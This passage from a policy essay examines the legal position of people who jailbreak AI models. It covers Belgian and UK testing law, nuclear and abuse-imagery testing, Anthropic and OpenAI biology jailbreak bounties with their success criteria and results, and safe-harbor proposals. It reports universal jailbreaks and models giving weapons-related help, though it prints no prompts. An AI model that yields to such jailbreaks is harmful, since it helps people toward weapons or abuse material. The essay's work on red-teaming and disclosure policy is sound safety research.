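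In Britain, Security Minister Dan Jarvis said on December 3, 2025 that the government intended to update the Computer Misuse Act, the country's main hacking law. According to Hackread, the government was exploring a statutory defense for researchers who follow certain rules. A researcher with such a defense could still be charged, whereas under Article 23 a Belgian researcher who meets the conditions commits no hacking offense.

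### Jailbreaks as vulnerabilities

Belgian law defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in an information and communication technology (ICT) product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. The center describes an ICT service as one that wholly or mainly transmits, stores, retrieves or processes information using networks and information systems, which covers a chatbot. "Susceptibility" also fits a model that the right wording can make misbehave.

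The difficulty is the phrase "cyber threat," which the Belgian law defines by reference to the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. That definition covers anything that could damage, disrupt or otherwise harm network and information systems, their users "and other persons." If harm to other people is enough, then a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent exposes a vulnerability. But a court could read "and" as requiring harm to a computer system as well.

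The rest of the Belgian law supports the narrower reading. Its title and purpose concern the security of networks and information systems, and it defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A recipe for poison arguably compromises none of these. The US Justice Department's charging policy presents the same difficulty.

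The law more plausibly covers jailbreaks that help with hacking. When Claude Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating an exploit in 2026, the danger was to other computer systems, which cybersecurity law is meant to protect. A jailbreak that makes an email assistant reveal someone else's messages is an even clearer case. The Portuguese law implements the same directive, so Portuguese courts would probably face the same question and might be equally unsure about the nerve agent case.

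The banned techniques could also cause confusion about jailbreaks. The Belgian center lists social engineering, or manipulating people into giving up access or information, as probably disproportionate, and Hackread describes the Portuguese ban as covering deceptive methods. A jailbreak prompt may contain a lie, such as a false claim about who is asking. The drafters were almost certainly thinking of lies told to employees, but a hostile lawyer could point out that the tester deceived the system.

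Many jailbreak testers may not need this protection, because Article 23 only excuses certain offenses, and someone who types prompts into their own paid account has arguably not entered a system without authorization. Testers who committed none of those offenses don't have to ask the center before publishing, because the law requires its consent only as a condition of immunity. Oddly, a tester who briefly entered a restricted part of a developer's system needs permission to describe a minor flaw, while someone who found a universal jailbreak from an ordinary account may be free under this law to post it online.

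The Belgian rules also apply only to products and systems in Belgium, wherever the organization has its headquarters. A tester who attacks a commercial model often can't tell which country's servers are running it, so they may not know whether the law covers the test.

### Handling dangerous outputs under these rules

If a court did accept a jailbreak as a vulnerability, the proportionality condition would suit it well, because a tester would have to stop once they had shown that the safeguard failed. The first lines of a forbidden answer might be enough, and asking follow-up questions until the answer was complete would look like finding out how far one could get. The condition is harder to apply to a universal jailbreak, because a tester can't show that a method works across many subjects without trying several of them.

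The deadlines would be a problem for academics. A jailbreak study may run for months and produce hundreds of successful prompts, which researchers often report together shortly before publication. In Belgium, the 24-hour deadline would run from the first success they had properly checked. The center accepts several flaws in one notice if they concern the same organization, but a researcher who tested five companies' models would have to notify each company separately.

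The full notice creates a risk because anyone who obtains its precise steps for reproducing a jailbreak can use them. The tester has to email these steps to the center in a password-protected file. The center encourages encryption but also lets the tester send the password by email. This is weak protection for a universal jailbreak that works on questions about weapons, though it may be enough for a flaw in a clinic's booking site.

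Article 22 then requires the center to preserve the complete report in durable storage. The center must keep the report confidential and limit access to authorized people, except where its tasks require sharing the information. So if a tester includes the model's dangerous answer in the notice, a government agency may hold a copy for years after the tester deletes their own, as the rules require. It is safer to describe the answer without attaching it. The center asks for the steps that produce a flaw and doesn't explicitly ask for everything the system produced. The tester should also redact the logs, since a complete record of the chatbot conversation contains the answer.

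The rules on deletion assume that the danger lies in other people's data. Portugal's 10-day deadline starts when the owner fixes the flaw. Many jailbreaks have no complete fix, so a tester could keep instructions for a chemical weapon indefinitely without missing the deadline, as long as they kept them secret. Belgium's rule is better here because the time runs from the report, but a "reasonable" time is vague. The center's more detailed advice, to encrypt files and store them according to the risk, applies only to personal data. A poison recipe contains no personal data but deserves at least as much care. If the jailbreak still works, deleting the recipe also achieves less than deleting patient records, because anyone who remembers the method can produce the recipe again.

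The consent requirement could stop a tester from publishing a dangerous method while it still works. The center's factors on severity, ease of exploitation and the existence of a fix make sense for a jailbreak, but they don't include the harm an answer could do outside computer systems. A cybersecurity agency also may not have anyone who can judge whether a recipe for a pathogen is accurate. The tester would need the center's consent to share the details with a biologist who isn't involved in the research, so it would be wise to include a biologist in the study from the start.

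Requiring the center's consent to publish may also suppress information that helps the public more than it helps attackers. The center can forbid a tester from naming the organization as well as from explaining the method, so a refusal could keep the public from learning which company's chatbot gives out weapons advice. A narrower decision would let the tester name the model and the general subject but not publish the prompt. The center seems free to do this, since it discusses each request with both sides, but its procedure doesn't mention partial publication.

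Belgium has a clear advantage over the United States when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. The tester may report to every organization affected, and Article 22 makes the center responsible for managing flaws that affect more than one. If the consequences could be significant in several EU countries, the center works with its counterparts there. It can also find the right contact at a company and pass on a report. This would have helped Barton-Cooper, who got only an automated reply from SpaceXAI.

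None of this protects a tester if the output itself is illegal to make or possess. Article 23 excuses only the offenses it lists, and the center treats committing other offenses as probably disproportionate.

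## Testing for content that is unlawful to hold

Child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest example of an output that is illegal to make or possess. In Britain, creating or possessing it is a crime even if the child is AI-generated. A developer may therefore have to commit the offense to test whether its image generator will produce such pictures.

Britain has passed a law that lets ministers license organizations to run these tests. The United States has nothing similar for abuse imagery, though its nuclear weapons agency has tested Anthropic's models for another kind of forbidden content.

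### The British authorization scheme

The government announced the scheme on November 12, 2025, as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained that it replaced a narrower clause on testing for child abuse imagery and added extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming. Two weeks after the announcement, he told the House of Lords that developers and safety organizations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested for such content (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

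The bill became law on April 29, 2026, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to certain offenses. In British statutes, "Secretary of State" means any senior minister with that title. Two of them, the Technology Secretary and the Home Secretary, would choose the testers, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025).

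The government has mentioned AI developers and child protection charities as candidates for authorization, including the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed. Ministers could also authorize civil servants, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, AISI expects the government to authorize only "a small number of organisations." The Act sets no limit on the number and requires no specific qualifications, so ministers could approve a university lab.

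An authorized tester could investigate whether someone has built or adapted a technology to produce illegal material. For example, the IWF might examine a model that offenders have trained on abuse images and are selling to each other. A tester could also check whether an ordinary product could produce such material, as a developer would before releasing an image generator.

The regulations can provide a defense only to offenses on the Act's list. These include making, sharing and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating fake intimate images of adults. The list omits the Act's new offense of making or supplying a tool that generates fake intimate images. That offense doesn't cover possession, so an investigator may possess such a tool, but whoever supplied it would have to rely on other defenses. Ministers can add offenses to the list with Parliament's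 approval.

Section 111 took effect on June 29, 2026, but it only lets ministers create the defense through regulations. Both houses of Parliament must approve those regulations before anyone can use the defense. The published text of this part of the Act cites no regulations except those bringing other sections into force. The defense therefore doesn't seem to exist yet, and a company that ran these tests now would take much the same legal risk as before.

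### Storing and destroying the images

The Act leaves ministers to decide how testers must store illegal images and when they must destroy them. Ministers can set these conditions in the regulations or attach them to an individual authorization. The Home Office argued in the UK Government memorandum that the conditions would be technical and would have to change as AI develops. Parliament votes on the regulations, but not on who gets an authorization or the conditions attached to it.

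The government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards that protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support the researchers who may have to see the images. AISI is working on this with the Home Office and plans to consult law enforcement and academics.

Deciding when to destroy the images will probably be difficult. If a tester deletes an image immediately, nobody can steal it, but the developer has little evidence of what went wrong. Engineers may also want to keep the images to train a filter to recognize similar ones. The Act covers activities "in the course of, or in connection with" a test of whether a technology can create illegal material. Keeping an image for a few days to confirm a result seems to fit that description. Keeping thousands of them to train a filter is harder to describe as testing, so developers will want the regulations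 to clarify whether it is covered.

AISI and the child safety organization Thorn, which published a joint safety protocol for developers and for sites that host models, list reliable detection of abuse imagery in a model's output as an unsolved technical problem. People will therefore probably have to look at some of the images, although it would be safer if a computer could grade and delete each one before anyone saw it.

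Ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorization if a tester breaks the conditions, and the regulations may create new offenses punishable by a fine. The Home Office wanted this option in case a tester seriously breached the safety rules. The Act doesn't settle whether such a tester would also lose the defense. If so, a company that missed a deletion deadline could face charges for possessing the images as well as a fine. That risk would make testers much more careful but might discourage some from applying.

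### Instructions that are illegal to possess

A jailbreak method for generating child abuse imagery may become illegal to possess, like the imagery itself. Britain already bans possession of manuals on sexually abusing children, but that ban didn't cover guides to generating abuse imagery with AI, according to the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (May 2026). The IWF had found such guides circulating among offenders in 2023. Section 75 of the Act extends the ban to them, but the section wasn't yet in force in the published version.

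The drafters were thinking of guides that offenders write for each other, but once the section takes effect, "advice or guidance" could also cover a detailed report on how to get a particular image generator to produce abuse imagery. Anyone holding the report would then need a defense. The police, or a developer that receives it through a bug-reporting channel, could probably show a legitimate reason for having it. A researcher who kept a copy for a future paper would have a weaker argument.

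The offense is on the list for the testing scheme, so the regulations can protect an authorized tester who writes such a report. It isn't clear that they can protect an unauthorized recipient, because section 111 provides defenses only for people the Secretary of State has authorized. If the IWF found a flaw in a small company's model, it might have to decide how much it could safely put in writing. This is one of the few areas where the law might restrict reporting a flaw privately to the developer, as well as publishing it.

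### US law on abuse imagery

US federal law treats a computer-generated picture as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from an image of a real minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. A separate statute covers obscene images of children, including drawings. Neither has a general exception for research. The closest provision is a defense for someone who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them.

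That defense makes sense for a person who comes across an illegal picture by accident. It covers possession but not production, so it would hardly help a tester who deliberately got a model to make one. A proper test would also need far more than the two images the defense allows. Testers can't rely on the Justice Department's policy of not charging people for good-faith security research either, because it applies only to the CFAA.

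Companies have mostly had to use what AISI calls "indirect and imperfect methods." For example, a company can check that its filter rejects a forbidden request before the image model runs. But it can't safely turn off the filter to see what the model would have produced, so it may not know whether the model itself is harmless or only the filter is preventing harm. The industry's own advice has the same problem. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* recommends that testers stay within the law while imitating how real offenders misuse systems.

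Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who studies this area of law, thinks fear of prosecution is making commercial models less safe. She argued in a *New York Times* op-ed, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, that companies should learn how people can manipulate their models into generating illegal sexual content and then close the loopholes. She thinks current law frightens companies away from such tests because it doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. Based on her research, she recommends that Congress let companies test their models rigorously without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

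Riana Pfefferkorn's op-ed appeared on January 12, 2026, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced sexualized images of people without their consent. She called for immediate congressional hearings on a legal safe harbor, according to her Stanford HAI page. She compared the situation to computer security, where the Justice Department began protecting good-faith researchers only after major hacks by Russian adversaries, according to Newser's summary.

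The comparison is a fair warning about delay, but copying the 2022 policy would be a poor solution here because a later administration could withdraw it. Few companies would rely on such a promise to let employees generate abuse imagery. Pfefferkorn is right to ask for a statute instead.

In 2025 Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which would encourage developers to screen their training data for known abuse images. Screening could make models less capable of producing new abuse images, but a company would still need legal protection to test a model's outputs to see whether the screening had worked.

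State law makes reform harder because most states have their own bans on AI-generated abuse imagery. If Congress excused testers only from federal charges, a local prosecutor could still bring a case. An exception in one state's law wouldn't be enough either, because a state can't excuse a federal crime. A company with engineers in several states would need Congress to override the state offenses as well, at least for approved tests.

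The British scheme can't solve the American problem either, because a British authorization would be a defense only to British offenses. Many of the models that the British public uses come from American companies. If an authorized tester in London prompted one of them on a server in Virginia, any illegal image it produced might first exist in the United States. The company would probably have to run the model in Britain and keep the results there, and its lawyers might still worry about American staff who took part.

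### Nuclear weapons data

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out has no connection to the government. Read literally, the rule could cover a correct design detail that a chatbot pieces together from public physics papers.

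Motive matters more for Restricted Data than for abuse imagery. The main criminal provisions on communicating or acquiring Restricted Data require intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country, though for communicating it, reason to believe that someone will use the data for either purpose is enough. A tester who privately reports a chatbot's answer to the developer probably doesn't meet either condition.

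The government can also ask a court to stop publication. It did this in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had relied on unclassified sources, but a judge temporarily blocked the article. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the higher courts never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when it restricts private citizens.

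For an AI developer, the more practical problem is judging the model's answers. An employee without a security clearance can ask a model how to build a weapon but may be unable to tell whether the answer is right. A government weapons expert could tell, but might reveal a secret just by confirming the answer.

In 2024, Anthropic began working around this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. NNSA experts tested a model provided by Anthropic in a classified environment and judged its answers, then gave Anthropic only high-level results and guidance. Anthropic said in 2025 that it ran no nuclear evaluations of its own and didn't publish NNSA's results.

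NNSA also gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about topics such as nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and tested it on invented conversations. In August 2025, it reported that the classifier had caught about 95% of the dangerous conversations without flagging any harmless ones. The company could therefore improve its safeguards without learning which of the model's answers were correct.

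However, outsiders have to trust both parties, because they can't tell how thorough the testing was without access to the results. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which is often critical of AI companies, argued that if a model wasn't trained on sensitive nuclear data, its failure to reveal any doesn't show that the testers asked the right questions. Anthropic could reply that it mainly needed to know what this particular model could do.

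A similar division of work might suit abuse imagery. The police or the IWF could run the tests and give the developer a score, so the developer would never have to possess the images. Section 111 would allow this, since ministers can authorize a charity or a government team. But the developer might find a score alone hard to act on. NNSA could describe the warning signs of a dangerous conversation in unclassified terms, but it's unclear whether testers could usefully describe an image generator's failures without showing anyone the images.

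### Licensed testers and general defenses

The alternative to licensing named testers is a general defense, which anyone can use in court if they meet its conditions. British terrorism law has one. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offense to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, such as instructions for a bomb. In 2019 Parliament specified that academic research and journalism can be reasonable excuses.

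A university researcher who gets a chatbot to write bomb-making instructions can therefore keep them for a study without a minister's permission. If the researcher is charged and produces some evidence of this purpose, the prosecution has to disprove it. A company tester has less certainty because the statute doesn't include product testing in its list of excuses, though that list isn't exhaustive.

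Under British law, possessing child abuse images isn't a crime if the person has a legitimate reason. In *Atkins v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a case about a university lecturer, the High Court accepted that research could be such a reason but thought courts should be skeptical of the claim. That defense doesn't cover making an image, which a tester does by prompting a model to produce one. Another defense covers making an image to prevent or investigate crime, but a company that relied on it would risk a jury deciding that product testing doesn't qualify.

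Licensing removes most of that uncertainty. An authorized tester would know before starting that the work was lawful and under what conditions. The government could inspect the storage arrangements in advance and withdraw the authorization if they were inadequate. Offenders caught with abuse imagery would also find it harder to excuse it by claiming they were testing a model. For similar reasons, some companies vet the biologists who test their models.

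The main drawback is reduced independence. Ministers would choose the testers, set their conditions and possibly charge them fees, without Parliament voting on individual decisions. A charity that publicly criticized the government's AI policy might worry about its authorization. If most licenses went to developers, the public would depend largely on companies' reports about their own products. Publishing the criteria and giving rejected applicants a right of appeal would help, and ministers could put both in the regulations.

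A small number of testers probably could not keep up, either. The IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560 even as reports rose, which is possible because one report can cover a page with many images. But IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

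Child safety groups welcomed the British plan, but mostly as a beginning. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, said it "could be a vital step" toward making AI products safe before release. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC wanted the government to make testing mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025). Govender has a strong point, because section 111 permits testing without requiring it. A careless company could avoid the expense by never applying, leaving only careful companies to pay for testing.

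Testing before release also has limits that neither approach would remove. AISI warns that offenders will keep misusing models after release, especially ones they can download and run themselves. Someone who downloads a model can train it further on abuse images, so offenders may not be using the version that passed the developer's test. Pfefferkorn had already noted in a paper for the Stanford Internet Observatory that people can easily generate explicit images on consumer-grade hardware. A test of the original model could still show how much work an offender would have to do to adapt it.

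Licensing seems the better choice for abuse imagery. A successful test creates the material the law exists to prevent, sometimes with the likeness of a real child, which is a good reason to limit how many people run one. The argument is weaker for text such as bomb instructions, because the harm comes mainly from someone using or spreading the information, and a wider range of testers can find more flaws.

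Even a good licensing scheme would leave out people who come across illegal images by accident. Suppose an independent researcher is testing whether an image generator will produce violent scenes, and it returns a sexual image of a child. The researcher didn't intend to make it, which should help them in court, but they may be afraid to tell the developer. A narrow defense for people who stop immediately, keep no copy and report the problem would encourage reporting without letting unlicensed testers deliberately create the images.

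## Company bounties for biological and chemical jailbreaks

AI developers already run a private version of licensing through bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The company chooses the testers, gives them a set of forbidden questions and pays whoever gets its model to answer them. Its permission settles most legal worries for testers who stay within the rules, because it removes most of the arguments about hacking and circumvention, and text answers rarely raise the criminal problems that abuse imagery does. OpenAI's programs require testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) in return.

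### Anthropic's classifier bounties

Anthropic built its bounties around its constitutional classifiers, filters based on a written list of principles (the "constitution") for what content to allow or block. The filters focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They should block a request for help making a virus more contagious but allow a student's question about how vaccines work.

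In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as biology and chemistry. It ran the program with HackerOne and gave participants access to an unreleased safety system. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the test of this prototype, in which participants got ten forbidden questions and could use any technique to attack Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten in detail. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the test, and none found a universal jailbreak.

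The prototype also refused too many harmless questions, so Anthropic revised it and put a demo with eight levels online in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the demo, and four teams earned a total of $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak and another with a "borderline-universal" one. The other two needed several jailbreaks.

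The numbers are too small to conclude that the revised filters were weaker. If every participant in both tests had the same independent chance of finding a universal jailbreak, 1 in 339 at the rate suggested by the February result, a group of 183 people would find none about 58% of the time. So the first test could easily have ended with no winner even if the prototype had been as breakable as the demo. Anthropic had also changed the questions and the participants, which further weakens the comparison.

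Later in 2025, Anthropic tested updated filters on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced bounties of up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks, again through HackerOne. The filters were part of the protections Anthropic had developed to meet its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which sets stricter safeguards for more capable models.

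### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI opened a bounty in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required applicants to submit their name, affiliation, a short account of their track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited people from a vetted list. It sought people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, so applicants didn't have to be biologists.

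The first person to get answers to all ten questions with a single prompt would win $25,000. The first team to do it with several prompts would win $10,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success. In September, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept these terms but also required that the winning prompt not trigger moderation.

The 2026 rules were narrower at first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered the model only in Codex Desktop, the company's coding app. The program had five questions and no separate prize for using several prompts. Testing ran from April 28 to July 27, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

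On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the prize to $50,000. People can apply at any time with their name, affiliation and experience, and earlier applicants don't need to reapply. Since July 27, the program has covered only GPT-5.6, unless OpenAI has changed the scope again. OpenAI promised to tell its researchers about such changes, but not the public, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the bounty now includes newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

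| Program | System tested | What counts as success | Largest prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype filters | Detailed answers to all ten questions | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Demo of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with revised filters | Passing all eight levels | Four teams earned $55,000 in total |
| Anthropic, later in 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with updated filters | A verified universal jailbreak | $25,000 |
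| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | One prompt that clears ten questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | Same, without setting off moderation | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | One prompt that clears five questions without setting off moderation | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until July 27 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a preset biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

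The biology prize is still much smaller than OpenAI's top reward for an ordinary security flaw in its systems. That reward can now reach $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The gap may partly reflect how much a criminal would pay for a software flaw, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI thinks jailbreaks are less dangerous. But it gives someone with the skills to look for either a financial reason to look for the software flaw.

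OpenAI also searches for universal jailbreaks automatically. For GPT-5.6, this search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. Human testers are therefore valuable mainly because they may think of something the automated search has missed.

### The all-or-nothing test

These programs pay most for a universal jailbreak because making a weapon takes many steps. OpenAI wrote in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that it is less concerned about one answer getting past one layer of defense. It expects an attacker to need repeated help, tailored to whatever went wrong in the last attempt. A prompt that works on every question in a varied set is much closer to that kind of help than a single answer is.

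The number of questions strongly affects how hard the test is. Suppose a prompt gets a good enough answer to each question 80% of the time, and success on one question doesn't affect the next. In a single run, it would pass all ten questions about 11% of the time (0.8^10) and all five about 33% of the time. Cutting the list from ten questions to five would therefore make a single run about three times as likely to succeed, if the questions are equally hard. OpenAI didn't publish how hard the questions are or how many attempts it allows, so the 2026 test may not be easier overall.

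The same arithmetic also shows a weakness in the test, because a prompt that fails to get through all ten questions 89% of the time may still be very useful to a patient attacker, who can ask again whenever the model refuses.

OpenAI also requires the winning prompt to work from a clean chat, with no earlier conversation. Company staff can then easily check a claim by pasting the prompt into a new chat. A real attacker has no reason to follow this rule, or to use only one prompt. Half of the winning teams in Anthropic's February challenge relied on several jailbreaks. OpenAI would have paid $10,000 for a result like theirs in 2025, but under its April 2026 rules it would give at most a partial award, at its discretion.

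The moderation rule is more realistic. A developer can monitor for dangerous conversations and ban the account, so a jailbreak that gets its user banned after one question won't support a long project. But if moderation happens after the model has shown a dangerous answer, the user has already read it, and the jailbreak would still fail OpenAI's test.

### Set questions as a limit on harm

A set list of questions limits how much dangerous material a test produces. The company running a bounty decides in advance how much evidence is proportionate, whereas the Belgian rules leave that judgment to the tester. Once the model has answered five questions, a participant has no reason to ask about another pathogen. The company also knows roughly what participants may see, which helps it decide whom to trust.

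The list also makes grading safer, because experts can write a rubric beforehand that describes what a dangerous answer would contain. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used such rubrics in a separate set of biology tests by expert red-teamers, and some of the rubrics came from outside experts. If the bounty's graders work the same way, participants never need to know which parts of an answer are correct.

OpenAI sensibly leaves the questions out of its announcements. Even without the answers, a list of what a leading AI company considers most dangerous in biology would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. For a similar reason, OpenAI doesn't publish the scenarios it uses to plan its biological safeguards, though it has shared them with selected outsiders for feedback.

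The set list does much less to contain the method, because a participant who finds a universal jailbreak can get far more out of the model than the company planned. Only the vetting and the contract guard against this. Anthropic reduced the risk in 2024 by testing a safety system before its release, so a successful prompt didn't immediately work on a product the public was using. OpenAI had already released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 when it invited people to attack them.

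Private reporting keeps a successful prompt away from the public while the company works on a fix. Since a winning prompt must work from a clean chat, the participant could send only the prompt and let the company reproduce the dangerous answers. OpenAI doesn't ask for this in its public rules, which also contain no instructions on storing or deleting answers. The NDA forbids a participant from sharing a saved recipe, but it doesn't secure the laptop where the recipe is stored. OpenAI may give more detailed instructions once people join its bounty platform.

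Participants also need protection from account bans. OpenAI may suspend or ban users who repeatedly try to get practical help with biological weapons, and bounty participants do this for weeks. OpenAI presumably exempts them, since the program could hardly work otherwise, but its public rules require an existing ChatGPT account and don't rule out a ban for attacks made within the program. A written exemption would be easy to add and would matter to anyone who uses the same account for work.

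### What the public learns

Anthropic and HackerOne published how many people tried to find a jailbreak in the first two tests and how many succeeded, which gives outsiders a rough idea of how strong the filters were. Attackers can also learn from these figures that a universal jailbreak was possible, but the figures don't help them find one.

OpenAI's four announcements describe the rules but don't report any results, such as how many people applied, how many OpenAI accepted or whether anyone won. OpenAI doubled the prize for breaking GPT-5.5 18 days before testing ended. This may mean that nobody had claimed it yet, or that the company wanted to attract more applicants to the new program.

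The 2025 and April 2026 announcements apply the NDA to "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (completions are the model's answers). There are good reasons to keep a working prompt or a weapon recipe secret, but secrecy about everything else is harder to justify. Read literally, the clause stops participants from revealing that they broke the model, even without giving details, or that OpenAI rejected a jailbreak they believed was valid. It also covers failed attempts, which would be useful evidence that the safeguards work. The announcements give no end date for the duty, though the full agreement may contain limits or exceptions that they omit.

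OpenAI's reporting on other tests suggests that it could publish more. In its system card for GPT-5.5, a document about the model's abilities and safeguards, OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking that the final version worked. OpenAI published all this without revealing anything about the prompt.

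In the same document, OpenAI's summary of its biology testing is vaguer and doesn't give the number of attempts, jailbreaks or hours. Experts who kept trying could get the model itself to fail, but a separate classifier caught the most important jailbreaks, and the final safeguards blocked every severe one that testers had verified.

OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model in the bounty, withstood about 10% of the attempts in the most severe biology category of a standard set of jailbreaks, compared with 98% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates don't show how hard the $50,000 prize is to win, because a bounty participant has to find one prompt that works on a whole set of questions and may also have to avoid moderation. But they do reveal a serious weakness in a named model, and OpenAI evidently thought they were safe to publish. Publishing the number of people who have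 won the bounty would probably help attackers less.

Outside testers with different contracts can publish their own accounts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing biological disasters, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) discloses that an early version with its separate filters turned off rarely refused requests about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio published these findings less than three weeks after the final report, naming the model, the subject and the weakness.

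### The company's control over the test

The main objection to these bounties is that the company controls the testing of its own product. It chooses the testers and the questions, decides who has succeeded, and can keep the results secret.

The companies have a good case for choosing the testers. If anyone could join and be safe from a ban, a real attacker could sign up and practice. OpenAI also argues that familiarity makes testers better. It hired four private organizations to attack GPT-6 Astra and let them see which layer of defense had blocked each attempt. Some of their staff would have known OpenAI's policies and safeguards from earlier models. None of the organizations found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

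However, people who hope to be invited back have a reason not to annoy the company, and the public rules give rejected applicants no way to appeal. Selection may also exclude some of the best attackers. A hobbyist with no affiliation or published work might look unpromising on an application but be very good at jailbreaking. A company could reduce this problem by letting unknown applicants prove themselves on a harmless topic that it has told the model to refuse.

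A bounty's scope can exclude serious findings. OpenAI's 2025 questions covered chemistry and biology, but its 2026 announcements mention only biology, so a prompt that produced chemical weapon instructions might win nothing. The April 2026 rules also would not have rewarded a jailbreak that worked in ordinary ChatGPT but failed in Codex Desktop. OpenAI didn't explain these limits. A narrow scope makes entries easier to compare. The company also has separate bounties for other safety and security problems, which might accept some of what this one excludes.

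Control over publication is the hardest part to defend. The companies say that details could help attackers, which is also OpenAI's reason for publishing only a summary of its internal safeguards report. That justifies withholding the prompt for as long as it works, but not giving the company the only say over whether anyone hears that the prompt exists. In Belgium, a public agency makes a similar decision using published criteria, and a researcher can treat the lack of a reply within 90 days as consent. OpenAI's public rules include neither criteria nor a deadline.

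Secrecy could also endanger users of other companies' models. Suppose a participant wins the prize and suspects that the same prompt would work on Claude. The bounty gives them no permission to test Claude, and the NDA covers the prompt, so they may be unable to warn Anthropic without OpenAI's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want bounty contracts to allow such warnings. OpenAI could also warn Anthropic, but its public rules don't commit it to doing so.

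## Safe harbors for independent AI researchers

A bounty protects the testers a developer has accepted. People who were turned down or won't sign an NDA can still test a public chatbot from an ordinary account, but they depend on the developer's goodwill. A safe harbor instead commits the developer not to sue testers who meet certain conditions, and stronger versions also commit it not to ban them.

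In 2024, researchers asked AI developers to commit to a safe harbor for independent researchers. HackerOne wrote standard text for a safe harbor in 2026, and the EU put a similar promise into a code of practice that most leading developers have signed. None of the three explains how a tester should store a dangerous answer from a model, and only the EU code makes an exception for findings that are dangerous to publish.

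### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two voluntary promises, a legal safe harbor and a technical one. The legal safe harbor would cover anyone who did good-faith research and followed the company's disclosure policy. In the draft wording, the company promises to:

- make no claim under Section 1201
- treat the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws
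- waive any terms of service that would forbid the research, but only for that purpose
- make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues

The promise about authorization could also help protect researchers from prosecution, since it removes much of the basis for a CFAA charge. The paper recommends that governments write separate protection for researchers whose testing produces outputs that are illegal in themselves.

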